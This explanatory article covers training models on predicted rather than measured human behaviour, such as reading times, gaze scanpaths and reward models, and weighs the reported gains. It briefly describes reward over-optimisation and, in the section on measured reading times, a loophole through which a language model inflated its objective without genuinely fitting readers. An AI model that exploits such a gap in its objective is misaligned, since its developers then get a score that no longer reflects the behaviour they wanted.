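# Training AI on Predicted Human Behaviour Instead of Measured Behaviour

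## What it means to train on predicted behaviour

Training on predicted human behaviour means training one machine learning model on another model's predictions of how people would respond, instead of on recordings of how they did respond. The response can be how long a reader's eyes rest on a word, which part of a picture a viewer looks at, a click on a headline or a score in a satisfaction survey. Recording these responses is slow and often expensive, so developers record a limited number of people, fit a model to the recordings, and use it to predict responses to all the inputs for which they have no recordings.

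Eye-tracking data from a small group of people can be used to predict reading behaviour on texts they never read. A language model working through a long book can hold only a limited stretch of earlier text in memory, so it needs a rule for which words to keep. In *Long-Range Language Modeling with Selective Cache*, Huang and Hollenstein (2023) tried reading time as the rule, since people tend to linger on words that carry new information. Nobody had tracked readers' eyes on the books in question, so they predicted reading times using four existing eye-tracking collections, which cover news, a novel, film reviews and Wikipedia articles and hold about 1.6 million recorded word readings. Those readings came from just 54 native English speakers, in groups of 10, 14, 12 and 18, according to *Longer Fixations, More Computation* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2023), which used the same four collections.

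A small neural network learned to predict the readers' average time on each word, on a scale from 0 to 11. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 4.02, so its predictions were typically off by about two steps. The network then ran once over 286 books published before 1919, and predicted a reading time for each of their roughly 18 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model kept roughly the quarter of tokens with the longest predicted times in memory. It predicted unseen books slightly better than a model that had the same amount of memory but kept only the most recent tokens.

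Three years after that project, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same predictor to supply reading times for more than 75,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. The 54 readers had read newspaper articles and an Agatha Christie novel, but no chatbot answers.

### The chain and its notation

The procedure has four steps, whatever the behaviour:

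1. Measure how a limited number of people respond to some inputs.
2. Fit a behaviour predictor to those measurements.
3. Apply the predictor to inputs on which nobody was measured.
4. Train another model, the trained model, with the predictor's output.

Let x be an input that a person would see, such as a word in its context, a picture, or a chatbot's reply together with the question before it. Let H be one person's measured behaviour in response to x. H varies even when x stays the same, because people differ from each other and the same person can respond differently on another day. Let h(x) be the average of H over the people of interest, and let f(x) be the predictor's output. The average can differ between populations, such as native speakers and learners of a language, so a predictor fitted to one group may be inaccurate for the other.

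Most predictors of reading time learn by minimising squared error. For a given x, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(H − f(x))²] = E[(H − h(x))²] + (f(x) − h(x))²

The first part is the spread among people, which no choice of f changes. The best predictor therefore outputs h(x), and the error of a predictor f is f(x) − h(x).

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the sizes involved. Its predictor was trained on three eye-tracking collections, the largest of which contains 360 people reading articles from *The Guardian*. On *Guardian* articles outside its training data, its prediction of a text's average reading time per word was typically off by 15 milliseconds, where the true average was 193. On an independent collection, it was off by 16 out of 200. An error of 8% is small enough for many purposes. But the paper then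 applies the predictor to 496 news articles and to rewrites of them by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, and the rewrites' predicted reading time is only 3.5 milliseconds per word slower, less than a quarter of the typical error on a single text. Averaging over 496 pairs removes random errors but not an error shared by all machine-written rewrites, which could only be detected by measuring people reading them. The paper uses the predictions for analysis and stops at the third step. A developer who trained a model to write text with lower predicted reading times would be relying on differences of about this size.

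### Why developers substitute

Researchers most often cite the cost of recording real behaviour as their reason for training on predictions. Deng, Prasse and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding*, had gaze recordings of 69 people reading 5,456 sentences. They wanted to use gaze on standard language-understanding tests, which contain about 950,000 training examples and no gaze data. Even if they could afford to record gaze for all those examples, the finished system would need it for every new sentence it processed, and ordinary users do not sit in front of an eye tracker. A predictor can supply the gaze data for both the training examples and the new sentences.

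Privacy is another reason to use predictions. Deng and colleagues point out that eye movements can identify a person and may reveal gender or ethnicity. With predicted gaze, fewer people need to have their eyes recorded, though training the predictor still requires some recordings. In their review of the field, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis (2025) list much the same reasons and add that a gaze predictor may introduce bias of its own.

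For clicks and satisfaction, the obstacle is that feedback is sparse. A website can easily record clicks, but each person sees only a few of the possible items, most items shown get no click, and most users never fill in a survey. A predictor uses the available feedback to estimate what the feedback would have been in the cases that received none.

The last reason would apply even if measurement were free, because a model that generates text produces outputs that did not exist when anyone was measured. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that steers a language model towards easier or harder prose by predicting the reading time of eight candidate continuations at each token. A 500-word story involves at least four thousand unfinished texts, each of which must be scored before the next token can be chosen,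 and no laboratory could have people read them all.

### Three places where a prediction enters training

In the simplest arrangement, the trained model receives f(x) as an extra input alongside x, and its task does not change. Huang and Hollenstein's memory rule works this way, as does the method of Deng and colleagues, which feeds a sentence's words to a classifier in the order a simulated reader would look at them.

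Alternatively f(x) is a target, something the trained model must learn to reproduce. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention*, simulated reading times for a large body of news articles with E-Z Reader, a hand-built psychological theory of eye movements in program form. They trained a network on the simulated times and only then refined it on a small amount of human gaze. *Eyettention II* (2026) describes the same order of work, simulated gaze first and real recordings afterwards, as a use for its own reading simulator. The target can also sit beside the main task as an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training makes small:

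L = L_task + λ · L_behaviour

Here λ sets how much weight the behaviour gets. Huang and colleagues trained with a loss of this form on measured reading times, and replacing those measurements with the predictions f(x) gives the predicted version. A model that perfectly fits these predictions also reproduces the predictor's errors.

The remaining option is to use f(x) as a reward. The model being trained now produces x itself, such as a headline or a reply, and the predictor scores it. The model has no correct output to imitate. Instead, training makes high-scoring outputs more common and low-scoring ones rarer.

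Errors in f(x) have a different effect when it is a reward than when it is an input or a target. For an input or a target, the developers usually pick the texts beforehand, and the predictions, as Huang and colleagues put it, become part of the dataset. Some predictions are wrong, but the trained model has no influence over which texts the predictor scores. When f(x) is a reward, the predictor scores the model's own outputs, and every update moves them towards higher f(x), whether the score is high because people would respond well or because the predictor is mistaken. Suppose that 60% of people would be satisfied with either of two replies, but the predictor gives one 0.58 and the other 0.70. In a fixed dataset both scores would just be slightly wrong, but as rewards they make the second reply more common, together with whatever feature of it misled the predictor. Training in effect searches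 for outputs that the predictor scores highly, and if the search goes on long enough the result can be over-optimisation, where the predicted score keeps rising while the actual behaviour stops improving or gets worse.

### Reinforcement learning and reward models

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training on a reward. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes dialogue in these terms. At each step, the system observes a state (the conversation so far) and chooses an action (a reply) according to its policy, which gives each possible action a probability. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward. In practice, the system samples several replies, the developer's code scores them, and an update makes the replies that scored above average more likely and the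 rest less likely. This process repeats many thousands of times.

Choosing a reward involves a judgement about what the behaviour means. Gao and colleagues give the examples of a social chatbot, which is rewarded for more conversational turns per session because they indicate engagement, and a booking assistant, which is rewarded for fewer because extra turns indicate trouble. They also note that reinforcement learning with real users is expensive in many domains. Trial and error takes many trials, and most of the early ones go badly. An obvious remedy is to replace the users with a model that predicts their behaviour, and dialogue researchers were using predicted user satisfaction as a reward well before large language models.

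A behaviour predictor in this role is a reward model. The best-known kind comes from ordinary chatbot training, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, summarise RLHF in three steps: collect feedback, train a reward model on it, and optimise the language model against the reward model. The feedback usually consists of comparisons, in which a person sees two replies, a and b, and says which is better. The reward model gives each reply a single number, and its training fits the numbers to the choices through the formula

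P(a preferred to b) = exp f(a) / (exp f(a) + exp f(b))

Only the difference between the two scores counts. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means that 73% of choices should go to a, and a lead of two points means 88%.

This is the four-step chain again, with a stated judgement as the measured behaviour. Annotators give their judgements on request, unlike reading times or clicks, which are by-products of other activity. Once a model has learned to predict either kind of data, the same algebra and the same concern about errors apply. One prediction can also be an input to the other, as in Lopez-Cardona and Segura's system, which feeds predicted gaze into a reward model.

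Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Writing π for the trained model and π₀ for the model before reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximise becomes

E[f(x)] − β · E[log(π(x)/π₀(x))]

with both averages taken over outputs of the trained model. The second average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the trained model favours outputs that the starting model found improbable. The reason for the penalty is that a predictor is most reliable on inputs like those it learned from, and these often resemble what the starting model writes. The best possible solution has a simple form: π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(f(x)/β). Take the two equally satisfying replies again, with scores of 0.58 and 0.70, and suppose that the starting model produced them equally often. At β = 0.1 the overrated reply ends up about 3.3 times as frequent as the other, and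 at β = 0.02 about 400 times. The penalty limits how strongly training acts on a score. It does nothing to correct the score.

Säuberli and colleagues strike the same balance without training. They multiply the predicted reading time by a chosen weight and add it to the language model's log-probabilities. This is the formula above with the weight in place of 1/β. When the weight was above 3 or below −3, the text tended to become repetitive.

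Checking whether people respond as predicted requires a new measurement, and for a product in use the standard method is an A/B test. The company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance in everything except the version, so a difference in average behaviour larger than chance would produce is an effect of the version. The test measures H directly, but it needs many people. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a rise in click-through rate from 2.0% to 2.1% takes more than 300,000 views in each group. A company can run a test of that size on a finished model, but not on each of the millions of outputs that training has to score, so the predictor scores them and the A/B test, if there is one, comes after training.

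Any system built this way leaves open what happens to the predictor's errors, f(x) − h(x), once another model has trained on them, and how much of the signal still comes from human behaviour. Huang and Hollenstein also tried keeping the rarest tokens in memory instead of those with the longest predicted reading times. The simpler rule worked about as well, doing a little worse on the old books and better on conversations about films. In a related experiment, Huang and colleagues got slightly better predictions of Wikipedia text when they replaced predicted reading times with values computed from word frequency, which requires no eye tracker or readers to measure.

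## Predicted reading times as a target for generated text

A developer who wants a language model to write easier prose needs a score for how hard each draft is to read, and can use predicted reading time as that score. How much the score is based on data from actual readers depends on how the predictor computes it.

### Predicting the time on a word

The simplest method is linear regression. Researchers record people reading a text, average their times on each word, and fit a formula such as

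predicted time = a + b · length + c · rarity + d · surprisal

Here length is the number of letters, rarity is the negative logarithm of the word's frequency in a large body of text, and surprisal measures how unexpected the word is in context. Most versions also include these quantities for the previous one or two words, because a hard word slows people down on the next words too.

Word length and frequency account for most of the variation in reading times that simple predictors can explain. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the times of 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key to see the next. Length, frequency and the word's position explained 49% of the variance in average reading times. Adding surprisal from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, raised the figure to 53%. Surprisal alone explained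 21%, so most of what it captures overlaps with the simpler measures.

The surprisal of a word w is −log₂ p(w | context), where p is the probability a language model assigns to the word given the preceding text. After *She spread butter on the warm*, for example, a model might give *toast* a probability of 1/2, *scone* 1/64 and *keyboard* 1/16,384. Their surprisals are 1, 6 and 14 bits, since each halving of the probability adds one bit. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy extended in 2008, the effort of reading a word rises linearly with its surprisal. If each bit added 3 milliseconds of reading time, readers would spend 15 milliseconds longer on *scone* than on *toast*, and 39 milliseconds longer on *keyboard* than on *toast*.

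The theory concerns the probabilities in a reader's head, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists can ask people to guess the next word and count the answers, but this fails for unlikely words because no practical number of guesses can accurately measure a probability of 0.0001. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) points out that, on a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.0001 to 0.0099 matters as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.99. Researchers therefore use a language model's probabilities in place of the reader's.

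Fine-tuning does not require a hand-picked list of word properties. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces the part that outputs next-word probabilities with one that outputs a reading time, and trains the network on eye-tracking recordings. The gain over conventional models can be small. Cekini and colleagues, who built a predictor this way, also fitted four conventional models using 15 features, including length, frequency and GPT-2 surprisal. The best conventional model's typical error was 3.7 milliseconds per word larger than the fine-tuned model's on *Guardian* articles, but only 0.4 milliseconds larger on the independent collection.

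Newer measures add even less. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested whether people read a word more slowly when a language model's prediction for that word settles late, in the upper layers. They found that people do in data pooled over eight English collections and ten models, but adding the new measure to a formula with the usual predictors raised the likelihood of each held-out reading time by only about 0.03%. The best predictors also vary by language. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) describes predicting reading times from language models' internal representations, but in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, single-number predictors often did as well or better.

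### When surprisal stands in for the reader

As language models improve, their predictions of reading time get better up to a point and then get worse. Large recent models predict rare nouns and adjectives so well that their surprisal underestimates how long people spend on them.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, explain the reversal with n-grams, which are sequences of n words. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in a large body of text. A bigram model uses one preceding word, and a unigram model uses only the word's own frequency. They computed n-gram surprisal from six text collections, the largest containing trillions of tokens, and compared it with eye-tracking data. Unigram and bigram surprisal correlated best with reading times, and the correlation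 weakened with each longer context. They then tested copies of language models saved at successive stages of training. The models' surprisal fitted reading times best at about the stage where it most resembled n-gram surprisal, and the fit declined with further training. For one family of ten models, resemblance to bigrams correlated with the fit to first-pass reading times at 0.99 on one eye-tracking collection and 0.97 on another.

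Michaelov and Levy use timing to explain why stronger language models predict reading times worse than weaker ones do. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and preparing the eye movement takes 110 to 150 of those, so the decision to move on often comes before the brain has worked out how the word fits the sentence. Stronger models still predict some brain responses to words better, so Michaelov and Levy do not conclude that people understand language through n-grams.

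The finding sharpens a problem with using surprisal as the human signal. Surprisal comes from a language model, which learned from text, and readers' behaviour enters only through the slope that converts it into milliseconds. Consider a generator that scores its drafts by their log-probability plus w times their predicted reading time, where the predicted time is a fixed amount a for each word plus b for each unit of the generator's own surprisal. A draft of N words with probability p then scores

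log p + w · (a·N − b·log p) = (1 − w·b) · log p + w·a·N

Among drafts of equal length, this gives the same ranking as log p, provided w·b is below 1. A developer who makes w negative to favour faster reading therefore gets the draft to which the generator already assigned the highest probability. The recorded reading times determined a and b, but neither affects the choice. The method is circular because the predicted human effort is calculated from the generator's own probabilities.

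Taking surprisal from a second language model avoids the exact cancellation, but the signal still consists of text statistics. Reading data now help the developer choose the second model, but if Michaelov and Levy are right, the model that fits readers best behaves much like a table of word and word-pair counts, which anyone can compile without an eye tracker. The frequency values that Huang and colleagues substituted for predicted reading times also came from such counts.

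Surprisal is still a good guide to reading ease. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) used eye-tracking data from 638 adults, who read news paragraphs either in the original or in a version that language teachers had simplified, to test which scores could account for how much easier people found the simplified text. Traditional readability formulas, commercial systems and ratings from large language models all did poorly. Word length, word frequency and surprisal did well, with surprisal best overall. For a developer with no gaze data, surprisal is therefore a better target than a readability formula.

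Language models' predictions go wrong in some places that matter for easy prose. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared small language models with people's guesses at the missing last word of 3,085 sentences. Pythia's probabilities correlated at 0.43 with the share of people who guessed each word, and at 0.92 with GPT-2's probabilities. The two models resembled each other far more than either resembled people. Agreement with people was weakest for words that few of them guessed, though the small number of answers for those words may partly explain this.

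Garden-path sentences are a harder problem for predicted reading times. In *The horse raced past the barn fell*, readers take *raced* for the main verb, reach *fell*, and have to start again. Yoshida and colleagues found that surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 model accounts for only 7% to 19% of this slowdown, depending on the construction, so a generator guided by surprisal would hardly penalise such sentences.

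### Steering a story with predicted gaze

Säuberli and colleagues avoid the circularity by training their predictor on gaze data. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to predict the first-pass reading time of each word, using *EMTeC* (2024), which records the eye movements of 107 native English speakers reading machine-generated texts, the same broad kind of text the predictor would later score. On texts held out from training, the predictor explained 35.5% of the variance in reading time, compared with 31.4% for a linear regression on the length and frequency of the word and the two words before it.

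The text itself comes from an ordinary chatbot model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. At every token the program goes through four steps:

1. Llama outputs a probability for each possible next token. Adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens so far gives each candidate text a token score, and the program takes the eight candidates with the highest scores.
2. The gaze model predicts the first-pass reading time of every word in each candidate. The sum is the candidate's gaze score.
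3. The program multiplies the gaze score by a gaze weight, which the user sets, and adds the result to the token score. A negative weight favours text that people should read quickly.
4. Beam search uses the totals to decide which candidates to continue. It carries several unfinished texts forward at once, eight in this case, so one that starts behind can still overtake the others.

Beam search also reduces a problem caused by the two models splitting words into tokens differently. The gaze model's prediction for an unfinished word can be far off. Because the program keeps eight candidate texts, it can still drop a word once the word is complete and the prediction has stabilised.

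The table uses invented numbers to show how the weight affects a single step. The story so far is *The long walk had left her*. Predicted reading times are in standard deviations from the average word, as in the real system. The table leaves out the earlier words, which add the same amount to every candidate.

| Next word | Probability | Log-probability | Predicted time | Total at −2 | Total at 0 | Total at +2 | Total at +5 |
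|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exhausted | 0.40 | −0.92 | +0.3 | −1.52 | **−0.92** | −0.32 | 0.58 |
| tired | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.4 | **−0.59** | −1.39 | −2.19 | −3.39 |
| debilitated | 0.05 | −3.00 | +1.5 | −6.00 | −3.00 | **0.00** | 4.50 |
| discombobulated | 0.001 | −6.91 | +2.5 | −11.91 | −6.91 | −1.91 | **5.59** |

With the gaze model switched off, the most likely word ranks first. A weight of −2 puts *tired* first and +2 puts *debilitated* first, and both fit the sentence. At +5, a word with a probability of one in a thousand ranks first solely because of its predicted reading time. The real system produces repetitive text at extreme weights in much the same way. At +5, one story about a perpetual runner-up lapsed into a hyphenated chain of about twenty words.

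This method steers Llama's decoding without training its weights. A developer could instead use the prediction as a reward in reinforcement learning, but Säuberli and colleagues did not do so. Their study still tests whether people really read faster when a generator favours text with a low predicted reading time, which such a developer would need to know.

### How people read the stories

Säuberli and colleagues generated 18 stories, one for each combination of six prompts and three weights (−2, 0 and +2). They recorded the eye movements of 12 native speakers of English and 12 non-native speakers with advanced English. Each participant read six stories with different plots, two at each weight, so each story had about four readers from each group.

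The steering worked in both directions. The table gives first-pass reading time per word in milliseconds, before and after a statistical adjustment.

| | Native readers | Non-native readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average at weight 0 | 90.1 | 129.9 |
| Change at weight +2 | +30.3 | +47.7 |
| Change at weight −2 | −11.4 | −13.4 |
| Change at +2, adjusted for word length and familiarity | −0.1 | +8.1 |
| Change at −2, adjusted for word length and familiarity | −0.7 | +0.1 |

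Slowing people down was easier than speeding them up. Säuberli and colleagues' explanation is that a writer can always make a text harder, but even the easiest text takes some time to read. Both groups also rated the stories as more difficult on a four-point scale when the weight was higher, and non-native readers found the +2 stories much harder and less natural. The weight barely affected how interesting people found the stories.

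The predictor's word-by-word predictions also correlated with the new reading times, at 0.552 for native readers and 0.585 for non-native readers, compared with 0.596 on the held-out part of its original data. The drop is small, considering that the readers were new and the predictor had helped choose the words. This result covers only moderate weights, because nobody read the stories generated at weights where the text degraded badly.

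The adjusted rows of the table show how the steering affected reading times. Säuberli and colleagues fitted a second statistical model that also included each word's length and its prevalence (the proportion of native speakers who know it). If the gaze-guided stories were harder or easier for any other reason, the weight should still have had an effect in this model. For native readers, it had none. They spent about as long on a word of a given length and familiarity in a +2 story as in an unsteered one, but the +2 stories contained more long and unfamiliar words. Each extra letter added about 21 milliseconds to native readers' reading time, so making words one and a half letters longer on average would be enough to produce the whole slowdown.

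A rule that favours short, well-known words could therefore probably have had the same effect on native readers without a gaze model. This is an inference, because the study included no stories written under such a rule. The predictor did capture more than length and frequency, since it outperformed them by four percentage points on held-out text. But this extra information had no detectable effect on native readers, although the study had so few readers that it could have missed an effect of up to about 4 milliseconds per word. This may be because replacing a long word with a short one lowers the predicted time more than almost any other change available at a single token, so the search mostly makes that change. The gaze data may still have helped in weighing length against familiarity, since someone writing a rule by hand would have to guess the balance.

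Non-native readers are a partial exception. In the +2 stories, they took 8.1 milliseconds longer per word than word length and prevalence could explain. The most likely reason is still vocabulary, because the prevalence figures come from native speakers, and a word that nearly all of them know can be new to a learner. More complicated syntax is another possibility, though Säuberli and colleagues found no direct evidence for it.

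The choice of first-pass time contributes to this result because it responds mainly to the word itself, whereas trouble with a sentence's structure tends to show up when people reread. Säuberli and colleagues also tried go-past time, which includes this rereading, but their model predicted it substantially worse. A predictor that simulates whole scanpaths might do better. For now, "easier" has a narrower meaning in this method than it does for a teacher. Higher gaze weights tended to produce longer words and shorter sentences, so steering for ease lengthens sentences. The teachers whose work Gruteke Klein and colleagues studied instead cut the average sentence from 20.8 words to 16.9 and barely changed average word length, from 4.9 letters to 4.7. Their versions reduced total reading time by 12 milliseconds per word for native readers and 32 for non-native readers. These figures are not directly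 comparable with first-pass times on short stories, but they suggest that learners can benefit considerably from changes that gaze guidance does not make.

### Training on measured reading times

Two years earlier, in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) had used measured reading times to change a language model's weights. They computed GPT-2's surprisal for each word in texts that people had read with an eye tracker, then fitted a regression that predicted the recorded first-pass times from surprisal, word length and frequency. They adjusted GPT-2's weights to reduce the regression's error, refitted the regression, and repeated the process for 5,000 steps. This trained the model to assign higher surprisal to words that people had read more slowly.

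On most combinations of training and test data, the new surprisals fitted unseen reading times better. At the best point in training, surprisal's contribution to the fit had risen by 2% to 81%. The training also made the language model worse at predicting text and slightly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and its writing became more repetitive. When the largest GPT-2 was trained on a collection with 84 readers, the share of distinct words in its continuations fell from 85% to 69%. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced both the damage and the improvement in fit.

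Kiegeland and colleagues trained on recorded reading times to make a model's expectations resemble a reader's, whereas Säuberli and colleagues' gaze guidance uses predicted reading times to produce text that people read faster or slower. Training on recordings avoids prediction error, because the target is what people did on those exact words. But it works only for texts whose reading times have been recorded. Kiegeland and colleagues had no reading times for text the model had generated, so they trained on newspaper articles, fiction, film reviews and Wikipedia sentences instead.

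Training on measured reading times can also improve a language model in ways that training on text alone did not. Yoshida and colleagues applied the same method to garden-path sentences, each read by 220 to 440 people. On sentences whose verbs were not used in training, the share of the slowdown explained by the smallest GPT-2 rose from 7–19% to 73–83%. The model's fit to ordinary reading also improved, but its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words, worsened from 53 to 80. After this training, surprisal carries information from readers, so the charge of circularity no longer fully applies.

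Even with real measurements, the training objective had a loophole. The regression uses ordinary words to estimate how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time, then multiplies that rate by the surprisal at the difficult word to predict the slowdown there. In early trials, the language model could raise the predicted slowdown by lowering surprisal everywhere else. The measured reading times for ordinary words stayed the same, so the regression estimated a higher rate, which raised the prediction at the difficult word. Yoshida and colleagues closed the loophole by penalising changes in the rate.

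### Estimated reading times for machine-written news

In their October 2026 comparison of news articles with machine-written rewrites, Cekini and colleagues report that the rewrites take slightly less time to read in total, even though they take longer per word. Both findings describe the predictor's output, because no one read the articles for the study. The researchers call for studies with human participants.

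The analysis of causes has the same limitation. Words in the rewrites were 6% longer on average, and articles whose words lengthened more also had larger increases in predicted time per word, with a correlation of 0.59. A predictor that has learned from eye-tracking data that long words take longer to read will produce this pattern regardless of how people would read these articles. The correlation shows which properties of the text affect the predictions, but it is not separate evidence that the rewrites are harder to read.

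Machine-written text also combines word length, rarity and predictability in an unusual way. In most human prose, long and rare words tend to be hard to predict. The rewrites had longer and rarer words than the originals, yet their average surprisal was 6.5% lower. Whether people would read them more slowly depends on how much the greater predictability offsets the longer, rarer words. The predictor had to estimate this after training only on human-written articles, a novel and encyclopedia entries.

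A modest error in that balance would change the paper's main result. The rewrites were about 15 words shorter, which saves about 3.4 seconds of reading at the predicted pace. But each remaining word is predicted to take 3.5 milliseconds longer, which adds back about 1.7 seconds. If the predictions for all the rewrites shared an error, and the true increase was 7 milliseconds per word, the rewrites would take as long to read as the originals.

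## Predicted gaze in the training of language and vision models

Eye trackers record more than the time readers spend on each word. They also record which words readers skip, when they jump back to earlier ones, which passages they reread, and which regions of a picture people study or ignore. Several research groups have predicted these finer patterns and used them to train other models, mostly as an extra input or loss term and in one case to divide up a reward. Most report gains, but their comparisons often don't show whether the gains came from anything specifically human in the gaze.

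### How synthetic gaze is made

A fixation is one pause of the eyes on a word, and a scanpath is the ordered sequence of fixations.

E-Z Reader, which Erik Reichle and colleagues introduced in 1998, simulates a reader who recognises one word at a time and takes longer over words that are rare or hard to predict. Partway through recognising a word, the simulated reader begins to prepare an eye movement to the next one. If it recognises that next word before the eyes have moved, it cancels the movement and aims further along, skipping the word. Psychologists wrote these rules and adjusted a few parameters to fit reading experiments, so the program needs no large collection of recordings. But according to *Synthesizing Human Gaze Feedback for Improved NLP Performance* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2023), hand-written rules are hard to adapt to new tasks or to train together with a neural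 network.

Eyettention, a neural network from 2023, learns from recordings to predict the order of a reader's fixations, but not their durations. Given a sentence and the fixations so far, it assigns a probability to each possible jump, such as two words forward or one back, then samples one and repeats. Because it samples, it can produce several scanpaths for one sentence, much as several readers would. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) tested it on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences by counting the edits needed to turn a generated scanpath into a recorded one. The count averaged 49% of the length of the longer scanpath. Two people reading the same sentence also produce different scanpaths, so this figure is not an error rate.

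Khurana and colleagues' ScanTextGAN predicts both. It consists of two networks trained against each other. One generates scanpaths, and the other learns to distinguish them from recorded ones. The recordings come from 365 people who read sentences from *The Wall Street Journal*, shown one at a time. The generator is meant to imitate the average reader of a sentence rather than individuals.

Regression models leave out the sequence and predict a few averages for each word. Huang and Hollenstein's predictor outputs only total reading time, which includes rereading. A 2021 model by Bai Li and Frank Rudzicz outputs total reading time, the duration of the first fixation, go-past time, the number of fixations and the share of readers who looked at the word at all.

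| Source of gaze | What it learned from | Output | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | Rules by psychologists, a few fitted parameters | Fixations and durations | Most effects of a text's meaning |
| Eyettention, as Deng and colleagues used it | 69 native speakers, 5,456 single sentences | Order of fixations | Durations |
| ScanTextGAN | 365 readers, about 28,500 single sentences | Order and durations | Differences between readers |
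| Li and Rudzicz's model | Three collections of English reading | Five averages per word | Order |
| Huang and Hollenstein's model | 54 readers, four collections | Total reading time per word | Order, first fixations, counts |

None of these predictors learned from people judging a chatbot's answers, which is where researchers later applied some of them.

### Scanpaths for language understanding

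Sood and colleagues' 2020 system was trained first on E-Z Reader's output and then on human gaze data. It supplied predicted reading times to networks for paraphrasing questions and shortening sentences. The predictions went into the attention layer, which sets how much weight each word receives. On a standard set of question pairs, for which no one had recorded readers' eye movements, the system scored more than 10% higher than the best earlier one on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written text.

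Deng and colleagues used whole scanpaths instead. Their system starts with BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Eyettention generates a scanpath, and a small recurrent network processes the vectors in the scanpath's order. If the simulated reader looks at words 1, 2, 4, 3 and 4, the network receives the fourth word's vector twice. The system does this for seven scanpaths and averages the results.

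They tested how well the system classified 994 short texts, including film reviews and tweets, as positive or negative. An eye tracker had already recorded seven people reading these texts, which allowed a direct comparison between recorded and generated scanpaths. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

| Where the word order came from | F1 |
|---|---|
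| BERT alone, normal order | 82.9 |
| Recorded scanpaths | 85.8 |
| Eyettention trained on gaze, then adjusted to the task | 85.4 |
| Eyettention trained on gaze, then left unchanged | 84.5 |
| Eyettention adjusted to the task, never trained on gaze | 85.0 |

Generated scanpaths did almost as well as recorded ones, so Deng and colleagues conclude that their system removes the need for human gaze. But in the last row of their table, a generator that was never trained on eye movements came within 0.4 points of the full system and beat the version that kept imitating human readers. All of these gaps are smaller than the standard errors, which range from 1.2 to 2.3 points. Most of the improvement over BERT could therefore come from the additional network and from averaging over seven orderings. The table also lists earlier results for ScanTextGAN, which scored 84.8 with generated scanpaths and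 83.3 with recorded ones. If the benefit came from information about how people read, one would expect the recordings to do at least as well.

On GLUE, a set of standard language-understanding tests for which no gaze recordings exist, the gain shrank as the amount of training data increased. The average score rose from 60.5 to 62.8 with 200 training examples per task and from 70.5 to 71.8 with 1,000, but stayed at 78.5 with the full training sets. With full data, the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 53.9 to 50.2. Deng and colleagues had expected difficulty on this test because their method rearranges words, and grammaticality depends on their original order.

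### Predicted gaze inside a reward model

In GazeReward, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues gave a reward model predicted gaze. The reward model trains as usual on human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, while the gaze predictor stays fixed. For each answer, the predictor processes the prompt and the answer and outputs gaze measures for every token. A small network converts these measures into vectors of the same size as the reward model's word vectors. The system then either places the new vectors before the text, between two special markers, or adds them one by one to the word vectors.

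The baseline is the same reward model with text alone. The table shows how often each model scored the answer people preferred higher than the other, using the best gaze variant in each case. The test sets are small. OASST1, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers, provides 416 pairs, and HelpSteer2, a set of answers with helpfulness ratings, provides 364.

| Reward model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
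|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Choosing the best variant slightly overstates the improvement, but every gaze variant beat its baseline on both sets. A much larger figure comes from RewardBench, a harder collection of comparisons, where Mistral's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%, a relative gain of 47%. Guessing would get about 50%, so nearly half of that increase only brought Mistral up to chance.

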